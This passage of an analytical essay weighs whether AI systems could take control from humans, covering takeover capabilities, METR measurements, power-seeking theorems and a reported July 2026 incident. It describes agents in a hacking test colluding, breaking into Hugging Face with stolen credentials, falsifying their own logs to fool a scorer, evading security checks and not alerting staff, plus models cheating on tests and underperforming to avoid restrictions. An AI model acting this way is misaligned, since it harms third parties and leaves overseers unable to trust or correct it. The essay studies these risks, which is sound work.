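None of these figures estimates the chance of dethronement. That chance could be higher, because the figures leave out worlds in which AI systems govern people kindly, or lower, because they include cases in which terrorists use AI to destroy humanity. The figures also cover thousands of years, so someone could accept the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent and still think Christiano's 10 per cent within a single year is far too high.

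### Claims that depended on weaker AI

Several sceptical claims from 2023 to 2025 relied on weaknesses that AI no longer has. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that making language models larger would never produce general intelligence, and other sceptics doubted that such models could learn to plan. Agents now plan and carry out long tasks. Others worried that developers would run out of human writing to train on and that models would learn badly from text written by other models, but progress continued, as the mathematical results that helped change Christiano's mind show.

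Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A little over a year later, they and Bommasani were designing tests to give early warning of it. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

Some barriers to adoption also turned out to be weak. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose its slower "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically instead of relying on users to pick one from a menu. A developer can remove this kind of barrier overnight by changing its product, but it cannot remove legal barriers such as malpractice law that way.

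They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is narrow. An AI system that is very good at raising money for charity would not refute it, because donors may be glad to give. A takeover would not have to involve that kind of persuasion either, since AI agents with money could pay people to help.

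The claims about law, liability and permission don't depend on AI being weak. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025 and interest in their essay rose, Narayanan and Kapoor told new supporters that neither a poor model nor a breakthrough the next day should decide whether they agreed with it. It would count against these claims if hospitals, armies and governments gave AI systems authority faster than they learned to supervise them, or if systems took that authority without permission.

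## What AI systems would have to be able to do

How capable an AI system must be to dethrone humans depends on whether it seizes authority or people willingly put it in charge. A takeover requires much more capability than gradual disempowerment. The insurer's pricing system in the earlier example only had to set prices faster and more cheaply than the staff, without hiding from anyone or outwitting them.

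### Abilities that would help a system escape control

Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could help AI systems undermine human control. They define each ability by what a system does, so the list applies whether or not AI is conscious. They don't claim the list is complete, and they note that experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough.

| Ability | What it means | How it could help a system escape control |
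|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans, using many tools, delegating work and getting past obstacles | Pursuing a goal for months without human help |
| Deception | Systematically giving others false beliefs, including about its own aims | Passing for a well-behaved system |
| Theory of mind | Working out what people believe and want, and predicting what they will do | Anticipating what a supervisor will check |
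| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test | Behaving well only while somebody is testing it |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it | Acting unobserved |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to believe or do something | Getting human helpers |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Surviving a shutdown |

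These seven abilities concern escaping human control and staying free, which is only part of a takeover. A system with all seven might survive for years on forgotten servers without ever affecting a government's decisions. To dethrone humans, it would also have to control so much of the world's money, machinery or weapons that people could not overrule it.

### Why ruling may take less than exterminating

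RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, has studied what AI would need to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the analysis, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

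The team considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that even using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. An infection that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that an engineered pandemic or a deliberate, extreme warming of the planet could in principle kill everyone, though either would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident.

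They found that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep going without human support, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society began to collapse.

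The first of these is a propensity. The team concluded that a system would need all four to succeed, but thought somebody could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

An AI system would need fewer capabilities to rule humans than to drive them extinct. To rule, it could ignore a few thousand people on remote islands, whereas to cause extinction it would have to find them. Ruling might not require weapons either, if the system controlled the payments and communications that governments rely on. The system also wouldn't need to survive without humans, because it could keep them working. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials, nearly all British, could administer an Indian population of almost 300 million because Indian soldiers, clerks and railway workers did most of the work.

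Ruling people is harder than exterminating them in one respect, because extinction is permanent, while a ruler has to keep people from regaining control year after year. British rule in India, for example, eventually ended. If an AI system started a nuclear war and the survivors governed themselves, it would have caused a catastrophe but wouldn't have dethroned humans. RAND's analysis is good evidence that causing human extinction would be difficult, but much weaker evidence that taking control from humans would be.

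### One overwhelming ability or several together

Bengio and colleagues think that to take over, a system would have to use several abilities together, over long periods and in the real world, where plans go wrong. Some other accounts of takeover rely on a single extraordinary ability. For example, a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would not need to be good at hacking, because people would give it whatever access it asked for.

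One ability can partly make up for the lack of another. A system that could steal money could pay people to do what it couldn't do itself. But soldiers don't obey whoever controls their computers, and anyone a persuasive system failed to persuade could raise the alarm. A single ability would be enough only if it were so far beyond human defences that nobody could respond in time, and researchers have measured nothing close to that.

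If a takeover needs many steps, reliability matters a great deal. If a plan has 20 steps and any failure ends it, a system that completes each step 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of success. At 99 per cent per step, the chance rises to 82 per cent, so a modest gain in reliability can make a long plan likely to succeed. A system that can notice its mistakes and try again does better still, provided nobody catches it, which is why adaptation and concealment are such important dangerous abilities.

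How capable an AI system must be to take over also depends on how much control people have already given it. A system that runs a country's payments and electricity grid needs far less skill to seize control than one that starts on a single rented server. The more carefully people deploy AI systems, the more capable a system must be to take over, so there is no fixed level of capability at which a takeover becomes possible.

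### Power, chips and repair

AI systems depend on people to generate electricity, make chips and fix whatever breaks. A data centre that loses power stops as soon as its backup runs out, but losing the chip factories would take years to have much effect. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, just over half would still be working after six years. AI systems that had seized control could therefore put off learning to make chips, which is among the most difficult kinds of manufacturing, but they would need electricity and repair crews from the first day.

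They could get both by ruling the people who provide them. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone, where AI is strong enough to coerce humans but still needs their work. The workers would have some power, as Berlin's workers did when their strike brought down Kapp in 1920. But Berlin's workers knew whom they were striking against, while an AI system could pay its workers through ordinary companies, and many of them might never learn who was giving the orders. Even an engineer who suspected the truth would hesitate to shut down a power station that also supplied hospitals.

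If AI systems depended on human labour, people could resist by striking, but they wouldn't necessarily do so. To remove the risk of a strike altogether, the systems would need robots that could do all the mining, building, maintenance and repair that AI depends on.

Robotics is the weakest part of the case that AI could soon do without people. Industrial robots are good at repeating the same movements in places people have set up for them. But repairing a flooded substation means handling unfamiliar objects in awkward spaces, and a mistake can destroy equipment that takes months to replace. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems still had trouble reasoning about physical space.

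Since then, AI has improved most at work that a person could do at a computer, which is little evidence of how well a robot can repair a pump. Better AI could speed up the design of robots, but for now building them in large numbers takes human workers and factories. An AI that rules without needing anyone is therefore much further off than one that rules through human workers. The second kind depends mostly on the abilities that are improving fastest.

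### From half an hour to a working week

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not get past unexpected obstacles. The best of them could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Models also could not complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies run on new customers.

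That judgement was soon out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, reviews how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 performed that same month. METR's test set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

METR usually measures such progress by time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-week horizon has an even chance of finishing a well-defined task that would take a person a week, often in much less time, but it can't necessarily run a department unattended for a week.

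METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The February figure of half an hour was for tasks that agents complete reliably, so the two lengths are not directly comparable. The growth rates are easier to compare. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, the average that Bengio and colleagues gave for the years since 2019, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

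In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon might be anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do isn't equally difficult at every starting point either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it hardly affects the recent gains on longer tasks.

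Cheating is a newer problem for these measurements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

### Where AI still falls short

AI does much worse when answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on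 tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The gap also appears inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on test scores with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. The forecast length of tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

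Some of the abilities an AI system would need for a takeover are easier to train than others. An agent trying to break into a computer system quickly finds out whether it has succeeded, so training can improve that ability fast. Deceiving a government for years offers little such feedback. AI systems are therefore likely to become dangerously good at hacking well before they become competent at long-term deception.

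Persuasion may be a partial exception, because AI already does it fairly well even though the outcome is often hard to check. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, in experiments, content written by AI can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. That ability would be useful to a system that needed human helpers. But persuading an official to commit treason and keep quiet about it is much harder than changing a reader's opinion, so an AI's success at changing opinions is only weak evidence that it could persuade the official.

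AI agents have also come closer to operating without permission. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. Such a deployment might be small and easy to shut down, far short of the lasting one that begins Cotra's route to takeover. But this ability goes well beyond what Bengio and colleagues had described a few months earlier.

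### The pace of progress at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the remaining gaps could close sooner than past trends suggest. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

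In its main analysis, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

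METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. On that estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old pace without this help, instead of at twice the old pace.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, so it can't show how much AI helps a researcher decide what to work on.

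Outsiders can't fully check the larger estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would shorten the time available for safety work, though it is not yet the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. A dangerous ability that would have arrived in two years would arrive in one. Regulators, courts and safety researchers would not automatically get faster too.

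### Whether agents could take over the internet

Dario Amodei's warning of September 2026 is a useful test of these requirements because it is about a specific ability and time frame. In July, OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

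Amodei was describing what agents might become able to do, given that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He didn't predict that they would do it. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agreed within hours that companies should slow down. That doesn't commit Altman to Amodei's dates.

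Many security specialists were unconvinced. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls taking over the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet is made up of many separate networks that use different technology, so no single weakness would give an attacker access to all of it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that agents could control the entire internet, but a weaker one to the claim that they could do enormous damage. Many organisations rely on the same few suppliers of software and cloud computing. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. He thinks persistent groups of agents could already cause many billions of dollars of damage.

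Another objection is that AI agents need powerful chips to run. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the hijacked devices do simple work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, points out that a company selling access to a model can watch for suspicious activity and cut it off. Attackers who use a freely available model avoid that check, but they have to pay for the compute. Lee calls this a leash that defenders never had on earlier botnets.

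AI agents' need for computing power is probably the best protection against a takeover of the internet by agents that start outside an AI company. It also limits how many copies can run, and Karnofsky's argument relies on huge numbers of them. But it would not stop agents that had already compromised the company that runs them, because they could use its data centres. The protection would also weaken if models needed less computing power to do the same work, or if agents could steal computing power faster than its owners noticed.

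Dhamani also asks what "take over" would mean in practice, and Amodei gives few details. It could mean infecting a large share of the world's computers, which would be alarming but might not let the agents do much. It could also mean disrupting most online services for a few days, or controlling those services for months despite determined efforts to remove the agents. Amodei's word "persistent" suggests something close to the last of these, which is by far the most difficult because engineers around the world would be working to disconnect, clean and replace the affected machines. Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the idea far-fetched and complains that nobody has explained the steps from the concept to reality.

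The evidence supports a narrower claim than Amodei's, that by late 2027 agents could plausibly disrupt large parts of the internet and do great damage, since the tasks involved are the kind at which AI is improving fastest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, so the attack is better evidence of what agents can do than of what they would do in ordinary use. Nobody has published evidence that agents could keep control of most of the internet against a worldwide effort to remove them.

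Even that would not dethrone humans. Governments would still have soldiers, courts and the legal power to shut down data centres, and people could still meet, vote and generate electricity. Damage of a few hundred billion dollars is well below the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's fourth premise. But agents that could shut down payments or hospital systems at will could make demands. Whether governments gave in would depend on how quickly they could restore those services without the agents' help.

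### What would show that AI had crossed the threshold

A takeover needs several abilities at once, so no single test score would show that AI systems could carry one out. A test that combined those abilities would be more convincing. Researchers could build a realistic copy of a large organisation's network, cut it off from the real internet, and give agents a goal that took months to reach. A skilled security team would know the agents were there and try to remove them. Agents that kept going, found the resources they needed and recovered from setbacks without human help would have demonstrated most of the abilities that matter for escaping control. How long they lasted against alert defenders would be more informative than how long they lasted on an unmonitored server.

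Progress in judgement would need separate evidence. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful, or if models met Epoch's standard for an employee, that would suggest AI was catching up on work that is hard to check. A system that could manage a company for a year, dealing with staff, lawyers and competitors who made no allowances for it, would be much closer to being able to deceive a government.

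To show that AI could do without people, robots would have to run a power station and make its spare parts for a year with no human workers. Running a chip factory this way would be even harder. AI systems could dethrone humans long before they could replace human workers, because they could rule through those workers. Gradual disempowerment would require even less, because AI would only have to do important work better or more cheaply than people.

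Passing such tests would be stronger evidence than failing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly detect when they are being tested, and that in some experiments models scored lower after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A poor result could therefore mean that a system lacks an ability or that it didn't use an ability it has.

People who have seen the same evidence may also disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR, which had seen the private version of Anthropic's risk report, thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Developers could reduce such disputes by stating before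 a test exactly which result would make them stop, and by letting outsiders run the test.

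## Whether AI systems would try to gain control

An AI system that is able to take control won't necessarily do so. The engineers who run a city's water supply could poison it, but they don't. A person might order an AI system to seize power, but it is harder to say whether a system would try unasked.

Here, a system has a goal if its choices reliably push towards some outcome. A chess program therefore has the goal of checkmate, whether or not it feels anything.

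### Why different goals might call for power

The main reason to expect AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps help achieve very different goals. A system that manages a hospital's budget and one that searches for prime numbers could both do more with extra computing power, and neither could do anything if switched off. Bostrom lists five such steps: staying in operation, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

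Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. If both ideas are right, a system could be dangerous even if nobody built it to be hostile. He argues that even a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove anyone who might get in its way.

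Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents to reach their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would try to get power.
3. They would try to get so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people who chase money or power want to rule the world. So anyone who argues that AI systems would try to take over has to show not only that power is useful, but also that the systems would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower everyone to get it.

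Whether an AI system would seek power also depends on how long that would take and how likely it is to succeed. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most of us sensibly don't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. A robot whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped on the way to hoard resources.

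### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of this argument mathematically. The final version appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. They model an agent that moves between a fixed number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of moving that collects as much reward as possible.

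Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on, and if it stays on, it can settle permanently in either a library or a garden. These three endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, but we don't know which is worth what. Being off gets the 3 in only two of the six possible assignments, so an agent that cares about the long run would stay on in the other four, even if it had no fear of being switched off. If there were nine places to settle instead of two, being off would be the best ending only one time in ten.

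The theorem generalises the example. Suppose action A leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything action B leads to, with only the names of the states changed. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, A is optimal for at least as many of the shuffles as B, under certain conditions on how the states connect. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying straight away, even if they are nothing like the game's real scoring, because death leads to one final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

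Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

*power of a state = average over reward functions of the best reward per step from the next step onwards*

If every state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

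The theorem applies only to optimal behaviour in finite settings that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards, not random ones. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources in ways that harm others, but say there is no formal understanding yet of when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others.

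*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later relaxed the first restriction by extending the result to any way of choosing that depends on the expected utility of outcomes, meaning their value weighted by their probability. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that trained systems will seek power under most reward functions to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. They may not optimise it, because training can also produce a system that repeats behaviour that earned rewards in the past without pursuing the reward itself.

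### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad's most important objection is that the theorem counts possible goals without considering how an agent comes to have one. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do would greatly increase the number of swaps that favour crime, but would hardly change the chance that he commits a crime. Similarly, developers train an AI system on human writing and reward some kinds of behaviour over others, so its goals aren't chosen at random.

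He also shows how much the result depends on the way one defines the states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. There are now more options in Dreamland than outside it, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If real systems would behave this way, the danger has an easy fix. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

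Even if an agent did seek power in the theorem's sense, it would only be putting itself in a better position to reach its goals, which might include saving the whales or helping humanity. The theorem gives a reason to expect an agent with harmful goals to resist being switched off, but it doesn't show that agents will have harmful goals.

Gallow reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He then finds three biases in her choices, compared with choosing at random. Sia would tend to leave less to chance, preserve her current desires and choose acts that give her more choices later.

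He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. Keeping a very disruptive agent alive might leave more to chance than ending its life would, and having more choices later isn't the same as having power over anyone. The biases he does find can be slight. In one illustration, Sia chooses between three acts that leave different amounts to chance, with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent each if she had no bias. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the tendency to preserve one's desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require it.

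These objections refute the claim that mathematics alone shows AI will seek power, but they don't show that trained systems won't. Whether they will depends on whether training tends to produce dangerous goals. Gallow himself doubts that a trained system's desires would be random, and calls for less speculation and more empirical work. Training can go wrong in two well-known ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when a system that earned points for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Or a system may learn the wrong goal even when the rewards are right. One that learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests.

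Thorstad thinks that neither problem has come close to producing a system that would disempower humanity, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. Language models understand much more than those systems do. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

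That is weak evidence about what a model would do, because it gives up nothing by answering an ethics question. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier paper, distinguishes understanding what is wrong from being motivated to avoid it. A model could have that understanding without much of the motivation.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) rejects both the view that AI systems can't turn against people and the view that they inevitably will. People who hold the first view argue that developers train models to do what people ask, so a model has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner. Amodei replies that models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating that nobody wanted.

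The pessimistic argument is that developers train a model on many tasks, and if gaining power helps with most of them, the model may learn to seek power in general and then do so in the real world. Amodei considers this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else from that. Anthropic's researchers find models more complicated. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and later training seems mostly to select among these characters. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

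Amodei is still worried, because models behave strangely for many reasons. Some of that behaviour will be persistent and focused, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. None of these requires a general drive for power, although a model might also have a power-hungry character.

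He gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After Claude cheated, it seemed to conclude that it was a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. It is reassuring that such a small change worked, but few people would have predicted either the problem or the solution.

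Amodei doubts that well-behaved systems would keep the others in check, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may come from a few underlying models, so they could all fail in the same way. Testing before release may also miss the problem. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it treat a test as real use, it behaved worse.

Critics of the essay replied that Amodei had misstated the pessimistic argument. They said it is about what it takes to achieve very difficult things and has little to do with the character of today's models. In their view, plans that gather resources and prevent interference often work better, whoever makes them. A system that never considered such plans would be less capable than one that did, so somebody would eventually build the more capable one.

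Amodei's defenders answered that an agent could know all this and not act on it. A programming agent might recognise that taking over the world would, in theory, improve its chances of finishing some software, but if training has shaped it to think about code, it will still just write the code. Many capable people similarly ignore opportunities for power.

The critics are right that we can learn little from a harmless model today about systems built to win long contests against intelligent opponents. But their argument now depends on what developers will choose to build and how far competition will push them. Power-seeking is therefore a serious possibility but not inevitable, which is close to what Amodei said.

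### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides the most detailed evidence about what agents do when nobody is directing them. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of text. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into using the specified weakness.

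*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

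Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the exercises. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they had got the answer, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that checked their methods, so they could have had perfect scores by handing in the answers.

Instead, the agents organised. The one that had started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger computing budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Agents ran experiments that would teach the group about the scorer but were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. When one hesitated, another pressured it by arguing that its sacrifice would save hundreds.

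The agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details for the site that somebody had left exposed online. The next day the agents broke into its servers and spread through its systems. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time.

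Many agents recognised that this was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines. When an agent suggested emailing a real person for access to some data, a second agent vetoed it as manipulation, and the first obeyed. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

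No agent alerted OpenAI's staff, and the investigators found only three to six that considered telling a human. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board. Many agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained alterations. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. The agents also tried to get past automated security checks, but rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

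Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and found evidence of its own agents' involvement only on 20 July.

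### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and read agents' raw reasoning in about 1,300 records. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using during training since May, or the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. It also did not cover the questions that matter most for a takeover: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

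Wijk and colleagues also used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, and an agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
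| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, and it made mistakes that they sometimes missed for a while. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, supplying about 5 per cent of the agents, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The other 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't question. The figures on motive are less certain than the broad course of events, which is well documented by the messages the agents sent and the systems they entered.

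### Whether seeking a score could become seeking control

One reading of the incident is that the agents wanted to pass a test and had no interest in ruling anyone. Nearly all of them joined the attack to learn about the scorer. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work lost interest in Hugging Face once it seemed unrelated to the test. Others willingly ended their own runs, which systems with a strong drive to survive would be unlikely to do. A passing score is also a small, finite goal. An agent that has secured one has nothing left to protect, so taking over a country to get it would be wasteful.

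On another reading, the effects of such an effort matter more than its aim. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or login details, which are useful for almost any plan. Some reasoned explicitly about building up general capabilities for the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The sacrifices fit it too, because survival is only a means, and an agent may serve its goal better by helping others that share it. If people were likely to interfere with the score, stopping them would help to secure it. Agents that controlled the scorer, its computers and everyone who could change them would have dethroned humans, even if ruling was not their aim.

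The agents' mistake about the scorer makes this second reading more plausible than it first seems. They had the answers on the first night, but spent days attacking other systems because they couldn't be sure the answers would count. An agent that is never certain of success can always find a use for more control, particularly if it has a large computing budget and little reason to save effort. Still, overpowering a government would take far greater abilities than breaking into a company, and goals that lasted much longer than a test. Developers might supply such goals, for example by asking agents to raise a company's profits year after year.

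The incident also counts against relying on models' moral understanding. The agents could explain what was wrong with the attack, much as GPT-4o could explain what was wrong with giving people tumours, but most took part anyway. In Thorstad's terms, they were willing to rob the bank, but that doesn't show they would have accepted the loss of everyone's freedom for the sake of a score. The veto on emailing a stranger suggests that the agents still respected some limits, though it is odd that they would respect that one and not the one against breaking into a company.

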